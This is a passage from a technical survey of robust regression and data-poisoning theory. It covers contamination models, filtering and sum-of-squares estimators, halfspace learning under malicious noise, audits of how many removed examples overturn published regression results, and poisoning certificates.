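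In Huber's model, the corrupted examples are chosen at random, and the attacker adds outliers without seeing or removing clean examples. Under strong contamination, the attacker inspects the whole clean sample, then chooses a fraction η of it to replace with arbitrary examples. This attacker could, for instance, remove the few examples that show the effect of a rare feature.

With n examples, least squares has a breakdown point of only 1/n, because a single bad example can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (Zuo, 2022) gives the same value for least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors. The highest possible breakdown point is about 50%, because beyond that nobody can tell which part of the sample is good.

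### One bad example and four estimators

Suppose 99 training examples have x = 1 or −1 and y = x, and one bad example lies at (100, −100). The model is a line through the origin, so the right slope is 1. Least squares gives

(99 − 10,000)/(99 + 10,000) ≈ −0.98.

The bad example then has an error of 1.96 and every good example has an error of 1.98, so a search for large errors would flag the good examples.

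Least absolute deviations chooses the slope w that minimises 99|1 − w| + 100|1 + w|. Raising w from −1 towards 1 reduces the first term by 99 per unit and increases the second by 100, so the best slope is −1.

Huber's loss equals the squared loss for errors up to a threshold k and grows linearly beyond it. This caps the loss's derivative in proportion to k, but an example's pull on the weight is that derivative times x. The good examples' combined pull is at most 99k, while the bad one's can reach 100k. With k = 1.5 the fitted weight is −0.985, and no choice of k raises it above −0.98.

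Least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared errors. With h = 51, a slope of 1 gives a sum of zero, because 99 examples fit exactly. Any other slope fits at most one example exactly, so its sum is positive and the estimate is 1. The estimate would still be 1 with 49 bad examples.

An extreme target at an ordinary input is much less harmful, as the first column of slopes shows.

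| Estimator | Bad example at (1, −100) | Bad example at (100, −100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | −0.01 | −0.98 |
| Least absolute deviations | 1 | −1 |
| Huber's loss, k = 1.5 | 0.985 | −0.985 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 51 | 1 | 1 |

Generalized M-estimators, an early remedy, give less weight to leverage points, which are examples with extreme inputs. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, notes that the breakdown point of these estimators is at most 1/(p + 1) for p coefficients, which is under 5% for 20 coefficients. He simulated 30 good points around the line y = x + 2 and a cluster of 20 bad ones. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's loss and two generalized M-estimators gave almost the same line. Minimising the median of the squared errors instead of their sum gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09.

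Least trimmed squares is hard to compute because its objective can have several local minima. In the example above, a search that starts from 51 examples including the bad one fits a slope of −0.99. The bad example then has the smallest error, so the search keeps it and stops. This second minimum shows that the objective isn't convex, although Zuo argues that it is. Restarting from many random subsets usually helps when there are few bad examples. Still, when Zuo contaminated two of seven correlated points, the standard routine in R returned almost exactly the least-squares line.

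### Finite errors and small errors

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) warns that a small share of bad examples can still have a large effect on such an estimator. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, but if 40% of a sample lies far to the right and the rest is normally distributed, the median shifts by 0.97 standard deviations. The shift is 0.14 at 10% contamination and 0.013 at 1%.

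More data don't remove this shift. In regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of standard deviation σ, no estimator can guarantee an error much below ση, even with unlimited data. Maximising regression depth, the number of examples one must remove before some other fit is better on all the rest, gives an error of this order. Nobody knows how to compute this estimator efficiently with many features, so since 2016 computer scientists have looked for polynomial-time estimators whose error comes close to ση.

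### Filtering by unusual variance

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) treats regression as the problem of estimating a mean from corrupted data. This is possible because the mean of yx is the true weight vector w₀ when the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1.

An attacker can't shift a mean much without inflating the variance. To move it by 1 with 1% of the examples, the attacker has to place them about 100 units away, which adds about 100 to the variance. The filter uses this as follows:

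1. Compute yx for every example and find the direction in which these vectors vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would produce, accept the mean.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff beyond which there are far more examples than clean data would have, remove those examples and start again.

In the one-feature example, yx is 1 for every good example and −10,000 for the bad one, so the filter removes the bad one immediately. The same method can estimate the class means that the outlier filters in the previous section depend on.

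The spread of yx grows with the size of w₀, and so does the error of this basic version. The full algorithm therefore repeats the procedure on the residuals y − w·x of the current fit w, since the mean of (y − w·x)x is w₀ − w. In each round it sets aside examples with very large residuals, then puts them back afterwards because many may be clean. With about d/η² examples, the final error is of order ση log(1/η) under strong contamination. For η = 1% this is 0.046σ, before constants, compared with the limit of 0.01σ.

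Filtering can also make the classical estimators robust. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, remove examples based on their inputs alone, then apply Huber's loss, least absolute deviations or least trimmed squares to the rest. In the one-feature case, all three return 1 once the example with x = 100 is removed. For independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the filtered Huber estimator has an error of order σ(√(d/n) + η√log(1/η)), slightly better than the guarantee above. The paper also covers heavier-tailed inputs with bounded fourth moments, but the error is larger. Least absolute deviations needs no tuning of its own, whereas Huber's loss needs a threshold and least trimmed squares needs a trimming level.

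### Robust gradient descent and the condition number

Both methods rely on knowing the covariance of the clean inputs, at least roughly. If it is unknown, the difficulty depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions.

Robust gradient descent tolerates less contamination as the condition number κ of the input covariance grows. Ordinary gradient descent for least squares moves the weights against the average of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, and the robust version replaces this average with a robust estimate of the mean at every step. Suppose a fraction η of the data is corrupted, the largest variance is 1, and the current weights are a distance r from the true weights w₀. The estimated gradient can then be wrong by about r√η. If the remaining error lies in the direction where the inputs vary least, the true gradient has a length of only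 r/κ. This length must exceed the estimation error, so η must be below about 1/κ². That allows about 1% contamination for κ = 10, but only 0.01% for κ = 100.

A 2021 algorithm alternates between fitting the weights and filtering the examples, and tolerates contamination up to about 1/κ. Its error is of order σ√(ηκ), but its proof required about d²/η³ examples. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) proved in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* that about d/η⁴ examples are enough for Gaussian inputs. The running time is of order nd√κ/η, which is nearly proportional to the size of the data for fixed κ and η.

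The algorithm is unchanged. Its proof must show that clean examples behave well for every possible error in the weights at once. The earlier argument bounded the chance of failure for a single error vector by about e^(−n/d). Covering all error vectors requires a bound of about e^(−d), so n must be of order d². For Gaussian inputs, one can set aside the few examples with extreme scores along the error vector. What remains splits into independent parts, and the chance of failure falls fast enough that n of order d suffices. With 10,000 features and 1% contamination, the requirement drops from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improvement is in how the requirement grows with d, and few defenders will have enough data to use the guarantee.

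Adil and colleagues also give evidence that ill-conditioned data are inherently hard. Their first lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages and include the recent filtering methods. When ηκ is small, no efficient algorithm of this kind can achieve an error well below √(ηκ) on all problems unless some of its queries need about d² examples to answer.

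The second bound, for larger values of ηκ, comes from an attack on clean inputs that have variance 1 in every direction except a hidden one, where the variance is 1/κ. The attacker adds outliers that raise the overall variance in the hidden direction to 1. With η = 1% and κ = 100, outliers with variance 99 in that direction do this. The outliers also cancel the correlation between the inputs and the target. They can do both only if ηκ is at least 1 − η. The means, variances and correlations then match those of data with no linear relationship, so a learner has to detect differences in higher moments.

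Tests based on low-degree polynomials need roughly the smaller of dη²κ² and d²η² examples to succeed. This suggests that with fewer examples, efficient algorithms may do little better than a model with all weights zero. The evidence covers only restricted classes of algorithms, so it doesn't prove that every fast method fails. For κ below √d, no known efficient algorithm succeeds with as few examples as the bound allows.

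With about d²/η² examples, the condition number κ no longer matters, because the learner can first robustly estimate the covariance, rescale the inputs so that κ is close to 1, and then filter. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart had already found evidence that when the covariance is unknown, even for moderate κ, efficient algorithms need a number of examples that grows as d² to get well below an error of √η. Without limits on computation, about d/η² examples would be enough.

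### Sum-of-squares methods

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, avoid the condition number in another way. Like TRIM, their method starts by searching for a fraction 1 − η of the examples and a weight vector that fits them well, and the model could likewise do badly on clean examples left out of the chosen set.

Limiting the tails of the inputs prevents this. The inputs must be hypercontractive, meaning that in every direction the fourth moment is at most a constant times the squared variance. The constant is 3 for a Gaussian, so any 1% of Gaussian examples can account for at most √(0.01 × 3) ≈ 17% of the expected squared score in any direction. A model that fits most of the clean examples therefore can't be very wrong on the few left out.

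Searching over all subsets is still NP-hard in general, so Klivans and colleagues relax the problem. They give each example a variable that must equal its own square, which makes it 0 or 1. They then look for a pseudo-distribution over solutions, which assigns an average to each low-degree polynomial but need not correspond to real probabilities. These averages must satisfy every inequality that has a short sum-of-squares proof, and semidefinite programming can find them in polynomial time. The tail argument above has such a proof, so it also holds for the pseudo-distribution. Because the squared loss is convex, the average weight vector is then a good solution.

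For regression with Gaussian noise, the error is of order σ√η for any κ. The method also works when the true relationship isn't linear, in which case its error is comparable to that of the best linear model. But it requires solving a large semidefinite program, and Pensia and colleagues describe a related estimator as not very practical.

A robustness guarantee requires some assumption about the input distribution. If a feature is zero in 99% of the examples, an attacker who controls 1% can erase all the evidence about its weight. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm, however slow, can give a meaningful guarantee for arbitrary input distributions.

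The table compares the guarantees for Gaussian inputs and noise, leaving out constants and most logarithms. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true scores.

| Method | Input covariance | Examples | Error | Limit on contamination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive search | Unknown | d/η² | ση | Constant |
| Filtering on yx | Known | d/η² | ση log(1/η) | Constant |
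| Covariance estimate, then filtering | Unknown | d²/η² | ση log(1/η) | Constant |
| Sum of squares | Unknown | d²/η² | σ√η | Constant |
| Robust gradient descent | Unknown | d/η | σκ√η | About 1/κ² |
| Alternating fits and filters | Unknown | d/η⁴ | σ√(ηκ) | About 1/κ |

### Regression with clean inputs

Sometimes an attacker can falsify the targets but not the inputs, as when patients misreport a symptom but the clinic measures everything else. Huber's loss then works without a filter and has an error of order σ(√(d/n) + η), up to a logarithmic factor. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slower method can achieve a smaller error if the targets the attacker may change are chosen at random.

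With one feature, the method keeps only examples whose input x exceeds a threshold t in absolute value, and minimises the sum of absolute errors on them. This helps because corrupting a target by a given amount changes the slope less when |x| is large. With a million examples, η = 10% and t = 3, about 2,700 examples remain and the error falls from roughly 0.10σ to 0.04σ. The usual advice is to trim extreme inputs, and doing the opposite is safe here only because the inputs are not corrupted.

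The error even goes to zero as the sample grows. An earlier published proof had ruled this out, but Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues say that proof was wrong. The error falls slowly, though, and with a million examples per feature and 10% contamination, the part due to corruption shrinks only about threefold. With many features, the method also has to search over all directions, and statistical query and low-degree bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm can match its accuracy.

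An attacker who must choose the false targets without seeing the inputs is weaker still. The error then goes to zero as the number of examples grows, at any contamination rate below 100%, although at 90% reaching the same error takes about 100 times as many examples as with clean data. Even against this attacker, *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* finds that efficient algorithms may need more data than slow ones.

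### Linear separators with corrupted labels

For classification, the difficulty also depends on whether the attacker can change the inputs. If each label flips independently with the same probability below one half, many efficient learning methods are easy to adapt. Under Massart noise, the flip probability can differ between inputs but never exceeds some η below one half.

*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) assumes that a linear separator with margin γ classifies the clean data correctly and that each label is flipped with probability at most η. Its algorithm runs stochastic gradient descent on a sequence of convex losses and reaches an error of η + τ with about 1/(γ²τ²) examples. For γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, that is about a million examples, compared with 10 billion for earlier efficient algorithms and 10,000 for a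 learner with unlimited computing time. Earlier evidence suggests that efficient algorithms can't avoid the factor 1/τ². The guarantee can be loose, because most labels may be flipped at a rate below η.

If an attacker can choose which labels to flip and nothing is assumed about the inputs, it is computationally hard to find a separator even slightly better than guessing.

### Linear separators under malicious noise

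Under malicious noise, each example is corrupted with probability η, and the attacker chooses both the input and the label of every corrupted example. Suppose one input makes up a share τ of the clean distribution. If η is at least (1 − η)τ, the attacker can show this input with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one. The learner then can't tell which label is right and may get the whole share τ wrong. It can therefore guarantee an error below τ only if the noise rate is below τ/(1 + τ), which is about 4.8% for a target error of 5%.

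Nasty noise is equivalent to strong contamination, because the attacker chooses which examples to replace. By flipping half the labels of an input with share 2η, this attacker can force an error of 2η. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, beyond this unavoidable increase in error, the attacker's extra power hardly matters for efficient learners that must cope with every input distribution. If the distribution is fixed, the tolerable noise rates can differ by any factor, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. That proof uses a specially constructed class of functions, so it doesn't show such a gap for linear separators. The paper also shows that the gap is at most about a factor of two for algorithms that ignore pairs of examples with the same input and opposite labels.

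The next table shows how much malicious noise efficient algorithms can provably tolerate for a target error τ, again without constants.

| Assumption about the clean data | Tolerable noise rate |
| --- | --- |
| Some linear separator is right | τ/d |
| Margin γ | τγ√log(1/γ) |
| Log-concave inputs | τ |
| Margin and log-concave clusters, plain SVM | γ |
| Margin and log-concave clusters, reweighted hinge loss | Constant |

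Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions. If the data are assumed only to have a margin, no method that minimises a convex loss in place of the error rate can tolerate corruption of more than order τγ. This limit applies to the SVM and logistic regression. Like Huber's loss, both are vulnerable because an example's influence on the weights grows with the size of its input.

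Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, analysed an algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues for log-concave inputs with equal variance in every direction. In each phase, the algorithm keeps only examples in a band around the current boundary, gives each a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance is no larger than clean data would allow, and minimises the weighted hinge loss close to the current solution. The band's width halves with each phase. Shen proved that about d/τ examples are enough, whereas the original bound grew like d³. The result extends to nasty noise if the learner can collect a fresh sample for each phase.

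In *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), Shen showed that the tolerable noise rate need not shrink with τ or γ if the data have both a margin and tightly concentrated clusters. The algorithm weights the examples once and then fits a model once with the hinge loss. At the minimum of this loss, the examples' weighted gradients must cancel. If the model misclassified a typical input, the gradients of the many clean examples with similar scores would all move it towards the correct answer. The gradients of the corrupted examples couldn't cancel these because the weighted variance is limited.

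"Constant" here means a noise rate of at most 2⁻³², or about one corrupted example in four billion. For 1,000 features, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem also requires more than ten trillion examples. The margin must be at least 85 times the largest standard deviation that the theorem allows within a cluster. Shen made little effort to improve the constants but says this approach can't get close to a noise rate of one half.

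*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026) extends the method to separators that use only s of the d features. A cap on the sum of absolute weights reduces the number of examples needed to about s² log⁵ d. Zeng and Shen prove the result for noise rates up to 2⁻²⁸ and say that more careful constants would allow 2⁻⁹/k² with k clusters. With two clusters that is 0.05%, still far less than the 3% poison in many of the experiments described earlier. A simpler version of the algorithm also tolerates a constant rate of adversarially chosen label flips under the same assumptions.

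### The price on clean data

On clean data with normal errors, robust estimators are usually less precise than least squares. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of least squares divided by that of the robust estimator. Least median of squares has an efficiency of zero in large samples, according to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), because its error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for least squares.

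S-estimators, which minimise a robust measure of the spread of the errors, converge at the usual rate. But *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) gives an efficiency of only 28.7% for a version with a 50% breakdown point, which means that this version needs about 3.5 times as many clean examples as least squares for the same precision.

An MM-estimator is designed to avoid this loss by starting from an S-estimate and refining it with a more efficient loss function. The review *Robust Linear Regression* credits it with both a high breakdown point and high efficiency. In practice, its efficiency can be raised only so far. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* reports a recommended efficiency of 85%, the level at which the largest possible bias under normal data is no worse than that of the initial S-estimate. Small experiments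 in *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* found that raising the nominal efficiency to just 87% could make the estimates similar to those of least squares.

The newer algorithms avoid this loss but require sufficiently large samples and assumptions about the distribution. A defender who sees only the corrupted data can't verify that the clean inputs are Gaussian or log-concave, or that their fourth moments are bounded, and usually has to guess the contamination rate too. If the clean inputs have heavier tails than assumed, a filter may discard genuine examples, and the extreme inputs it removes are often the most informative. Huber objected to high-breakdown regression for a related reason. He thought statisticians should separate a sizable minority group from the rest of the data instead of suppressing it.

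Rousseeuw recommends running both least squares and a high-breakdown method. If the two agree closely, he trusts the least-squares result. If they differ, the errors of the robust fit show which examples are responsible, and someone can check where those examples came from.

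## How many training examples must change to overturn a result

An analyst who keeps using least squares can still check how far a result depends on a few training examples. The analyst looks for the smallest number of examples whose removal would change a coefficient's sign, or whose removal or relabeling would flip a prediction. An attack that finds 30 such examples proves that the smallest number is at most 30, but failing to find a smaller set doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate proves a lower bound, for instance that no set of 10 changes is enough.

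Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked this question about published economic studies. They were concerned with ordinary problems rather than attacks. Surveys miss people, records get lost, and governments apply a study's conclusions to populations that differ somewhat from the sample. An adversary who can delete training records could also exploit a result's dependence on a few examples. Trying every subset is impractical even for small studies. With 400 examples, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all would take 33 years at one second per fit.

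### The influence approximation

Broderick and colleagues give every example a weight of 1, calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls, and add up the largest effects. For least squares with one feature and no offset, removing example i lowers the fitted weight by about

xᵢrᵢ / (x₁² + … + xₙ²),

where rᵢ is the residual. An example therefore has a large influence if its input is extreme and the model also fits it badly. The same approach works for logistic regression and other methods with a smooth loss.

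The exact effect of removing a set T has a smaller denominator:

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over T) / (sum of xᵢ² over the examples that remain).

The difference is negligible if the removed inputs are ordinary but can be large if they are extreme. In the earlier example with 99 good points on the line y = x and a bad one at (100, −100), the least-squares slope is −0.98 and the bad point's residual is only −1.96. The approximation predicts that removing the bad point would raise the slope by 0.02, but the slope actually rises by 1.98, to 1.

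Broderick and colleagues recommend refitting the model without the selected examples to measure the true change. This rules out false alarms, but the method can still select the wrong examples. Suppose that in ten pairs of the good points, all with x = 1, one target is 301 and the other is −299, instead of both being 1. The least-squares slope stays at −0.98, but each point with a target of −299 now has a higher influence score than the bad point. The method removes all ten of these points before it reaches the bad point, so it needs 11 removals to reverse the sign, although removing the bad point alone would reverse it.

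Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found such failures without any adversary, in regressions with a single feature and an offset. Extreme inputs with small residuals caused some failures. Small clumps of distant points caused others, because removing one point from a clump has little effect while the rest remain. Adding up each example's exact effect doesn't solve the problem with clumps. With two copies of the bad point at (100, −100), removing either one raises the slope by only 0.01, while removing both raises it by 1.99.

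A greedy method does better. It removes the example with the largest exact effect, refits the model and repeats until the sign changes. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed it for this purpose in 2021. It was the only method to pass all of Huang and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real data. It can still miss examples that matter only in combination, and other researchers have constructed datasets on which it fails badly. Like the influence method, it can only provide attacks.

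### Exact answers with few features

In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) made the problem easier by allowing fractional removals, giving each example a weight between 0 and 1. Coefficients are the least-squares solution if, for every feature, the weighted sum of the feature's value times the residual is zero. For fixed coefficients this condition is linear in the weights, so a linear program can find the fewest removals that produce them, but searching over all possible coefficients is hard.

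They proved that an exact algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of examples n for any fixed number of features d, but the exponent grows like d³. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, every exact algorithm needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d. They ran practical versions on Boston Housing, a standard dataset of house values, using two features at a time. For most of these regressions, they determined the answer to within a factor of two, and they certified that some conclusions would hold even if half the data were removed.

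*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) used the commercial solver Gurobi on a similar formulation. On 94% of the Boston Housing problems, the solver's attack and certificate differed by less than 1%. The paper also gives fast exact methods for simple study designs. If the only feature is whether a person received a treatment, the coefficient is the difference between two group means. The most damaging removals are then the highest outcomes in one group and the lowest in the other, so the algorithm only has to decide how many to remove from each. This method solved all seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues had examined.

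With more than two or three features, the solver still found good attacks but often failed to produce useful certificates. Freund and Hopkins generated 1,000 examples with four independent Gaussian features, true coefficients of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The solver could not rule out that removing a single example would reverse the result. A method based on eigenvalues certified that reversing it would require removing at least 10% of the data, but this method gave no improvement on any of the real datasets.

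### Certificates for larger regressions

The formula for the exact effect also shows how a certificate can work. Suppose 1,000 examples have squared inputs that add up to 1,000, the fitted weight is 0.2, no input exceeds 3 in absolute value and no product xᵢrᵢ exceeds 5. Removing k examples can then lower the weight by at most

5k / (1,000 − 9k).

This is 0.196 for k = 29 and 0.205 for k = 30, so reversing the sign takes at least 30 removals. The true number may be much higher, since few examples are likely to reach both limits.

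Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, extended this idea to hundreds of features with an algorithm called ACRE. It splits the effect of removing k examples into the influence approximation and a correction. ACRE finds the worst case of the approximation exactly by sorting. The correction is at most a product of three factors, each of which depends on how long the sum of k vectors from the dataset can be. The squared length of such a sum is the total of all the inner products among the k vectors. ACRE therefore adds up the k largest inner products for each vector and then the k largest of these totals, which gives an upper limit on the squared length without searching over subsets. The certificate holds for any dataset. If the examples are independent draws from a linear model with light tails and there are many more examples than features, the certificate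 and the attack nearly coincide for small k.

Yes/no features for categories cause a problem for ACRE when a category has few observations. One of the datasets contains only eight observations from Montenegro, and removing all eight leaves no data to estimate that country's coefficient. The correction then has no finite limit, so ACRE can't certify more than seven removals, even if the coefficient of interest would hardly change. A second algorithm, OHARE, first adjusts the other features and the target for each category's average, then finds the worst way to divide the removals among the categories.

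The same algorithms can check how robust an individual prediction is by tracking w·x for a new input x instead of one coefficient. Their certificates cover only removing examples, not adding or altering them.

### Audits of published studies

Broderick and colleagues found that removing one household out of 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated effect of microcredit on household profits in a Mexican trial. In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, which used a lottery to offer public health insurance, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results they examined still held when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

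Some researchers have since reported the influence method's count as if it were a proven minimum. A study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 observations and 48 features, reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%.

Freund and Hopkins also audited a study of whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, which compares official figures with satellite measurements of the brightness of each country's lights at night. They quote the study as needing 5% of the data to be removed to overturn its result, but found that removing about 3% was enough. Later papers report that the influence method removes 136 of the 3,895 observations (3.5%) and the greedy method removes 110. OHARE certifies that at least 29 must be removed.

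The next table adds six regressions from a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. The study estimated the programme's effect on the consumption of poor households and their non-poor neighbours, who received no payments. The last column comes from a later reanalysis with Huber's loss.

| Regression | Observations | Certificate, least squares | Attack, least squares | Attack, Huber's loss |
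| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night lights | 3,895 | 29 | 110 | 170 |
| Poor households, period 8 | 10,781 | 119 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor households, period 9 | 9,489 | 126 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 178 | 555 | 1,145 |
| Non-poor households, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-poor households, period 9 | 3,769 | 17 | 21 | 124 |
| Non-poor households, period 10 | 4,191 | 20 | 26 | 162 |

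For the non-poor households, the certificates and attacks closely bound the number of removals needed to overturn the least-squares result. For the poor households, Rubinstein and Hopkins first got weak certificates because about 50 households accounted for over 80% of the variance in land ownership, so they put land on a logarithmic scale to get the certificates in the table. In seven regressions from the Oregon experiment, with over 21,000 people each, attacks needed 72 to 257 removals and the certificates ranged from 21 to 77, which leaves the true numbers uncertain by a factor of three to four.

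### Heavy tails, correlated data and small effects

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, proved a result that seems to contradict these audits. Removing k of n examples barely changes any least-squares coefficient when k/n is small, provided the examples are independent, their features and targets have light tails, and no combination of features has very little variance. A given coefficient changes by at most on the order of (k/n)·log(n/k), even for the worst choice of examples and even if the true relationship isn't linear. On the diabetes data used earlier, which have light tails, the change in the body mass index coefficient under greedy removals grew at about this rate.

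They argue that the fragile studies violate these conditions. In the Progresa data, household consumption has a very heavy tail. The non-poor households that the greedy method removed spent more than 2,000 pesos on average, compared with about 220 for all non-poor households. In each of the six regressions, the highest-spending household the method removed was at least 13 standard deviations above the mean. In the night-lights data, the removed observations came mostly from a few countries and from the first and last years of the study, so they were far from independent.

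With Huber's loss, the greedy method had to remove roughly two to six times as many households to reverse the sign in five of the Progresa regressions, and over 50% more observations in the night-lights data. The exception was the regression for non-poor households in period 8, where removing five households was still enough. The original coefficient in that regression was not statistically significant, so the reversal did not overturn an established effect.

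These results make it more credible that the programme raised the consumption of a typical non-poor household. They don't make the original estimate of the average effect more credible, because that average includes the few households with extreme consumption. Huber's loss gives those households less weight, so it can produce a different estimate. In period 9, for example, the coefficient for non-poor households fell from 23 pesos to 11. The Huber counts also come only from attacks, so smaller sets may exist. ACRE and OHARE can't rule them out because they cover only least squares.

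Correlation between observations explains why the night-lights result is fragile, and it is also a reason to trust the result less. If a few countries supply most of the 110 influential observations, faulty records from one country could affect many of them at once, and the result would depend on fewer than 110 independent pieces of evidence.

Even well-behaved data can produce fragile conclusions if the effect is small. For a standard Gaussian feature and noise of standard deviation σ, Azar and colleagues' formula implies that removing a worst-case 1% of examples shifts a coefficient by about 0.04σ, however large the sample. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.01σ, so a coefficient of 0.03σ is three standard errors from zero and statistically significant, yet removing about 0.7% of the examples would reverse its sign. With a million examples, the same coefficient would be 30 standard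 errors from zero, and removing about 0.7% would still reverse its sign.

Broderick and colleagues had made this point about the ratio of signal to noise. A standard error shrinks as data accumulate because it measures random variation between samples. The change from removing a fixed share of the worst examples need not shrink, because a larger sample has more of them to choose from. So the theorem guarantees that removing a small enough fraction of examples does little harm, but 1% may not be small enough when the effect is weak. Azar and colleagues are right that reversals after a handful of removals point to heavy tails, dependence or nearly redundant features, at least when the effect is not tiny. A weak effect is often enough to explain a reversal after removing 0.5% or 1% of the examples.

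Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. Cleaning the data first may not help, since they found that trimming extreme outcomes in the Progresa data didn't necessarily reduce the sensitivity. Moitra and Rohatgi explain that removing an outlier that works against a conclusion strengthens that conclusion, so the examples a conclusion depends on need not be outliers.

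### Changing labels instead of removing examples

Gupta and colleagues count a relabelling attack as successful if some linear classifier fits the new labels and gives the target the desired class. They state that finding the fewest label changes that achieve this is NP-complete, and base the proof on vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them.

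The construction has one feature for each point of the network and one extra feature. Each point becomes an example with only its own feature, labelled −1. Each link becomes an example with the features of its two points and the extra feature, labelled +1. The target input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −1. Without an offset, the extra feature must have a negative weight. A link's example can then keep its label +1 only if the feature of at least one of its two points has a positive weight, and that point's label must change to +1. The relabelled points therefore form a vertex cover. For a triangle, the smallest cover has two points, so two labels must change.

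However, the published proof allows an offset, which creates a gap. With a weight of 2 on every point's feature, 0 on the extra feature and an offset of −3, the classifier fits every original label and already assigns the target to class −1, so no labels need to change, whatever the network looks like. Adding many copies of an all-zero input labelled +1 closes the gap, because changing all their labels would take too many changes and the offset therefore can't be negative. The problem is still hard for linear classifiers with an offset.

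Gupta and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the number of training examples that must change. For the upper bound, they add more copies of the target with the desired label than there are training examples, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. They tested this on 15 datasets of 1,335 to 80,136 training examples each.

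The average upper limit on the share of training labels that must change ranged from about 1%, for handwritten 0s and 4s, to 32%, for loan applications. The victim might not train the classifier used in the measure, so Gupta and colleagues also changed the labels their method had selected, then trained new classifiers on the altered data.

| Datasets | Average share of labels changed | Target received the desired class |
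| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.8% | 17% |
| Six others with few changes | 3–11% | 21–61% |
| Eight with many changes | 13–32% | 93–100% |

So the attacks that appear to need the fewest label changes are also the least reliable. The two-label attack on a handwritten 0 described earlier comes from the dataset with the lowest success rate. High counts can also be misleading, because they include every training example that the classifier gets wrong. On data that no linear classifier can fit, many labels would have to change even for a target that already has the desired class, so a high count can reflect noisy data rather than a prediction that is hard to change.

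The lower limits on how many labels would have to change were mostly too weak to be useful. They averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. On census data the median was zero, although the limit was above 500 labels for 5% of test inputs.

### Certificates for the whole training process

A defender who can choose the training method can make certification easier by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one classifier on each and taking a majority vote. Adding, removing or relabelling one example can then change only one vote. If 101 classifiers vote 71 to 30, an attacker has to change at least 21 examples to reverse the outcome. However, the defender has to train many models, each on a small share of the data.

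*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies an ordinary training run. After each step of gradient descent, the method calculates a region that contains all the weights an attacker could have produced. If every set of weights in the final region gives the same prediction, no allowed attack can change that prediction. The method covers added, removed and altered examples, and also applies to neural networks.

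The calculated regions can become far larger than the true ones. Suppose a model has one weight, every input is 1, and each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the average target. An attacker who can change one of 100 targets by up to 1 can shift that average by up to 0.01 in either direction, so the weight's true range is never wider than 0.02. Simple interval arithmetic calculates the slope's range separately from the weight's range and ignores that a higher weight is also pulled back more strongly. The weight's calculated range therefore grows by more than a tenth at every step and reaches 2.3 after 50 steps, over 100 times the true range. More precise methods limit this growth but need more computation.

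Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the excess by writing the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the test predictions as constraints in one optimisation problem, with yes/no variables marking the altered examples. Every solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also computes a bound on the damage any remaining solution could do, which serves as a certificate. If the best attack found reaches that bound, the worst case is known exactly.

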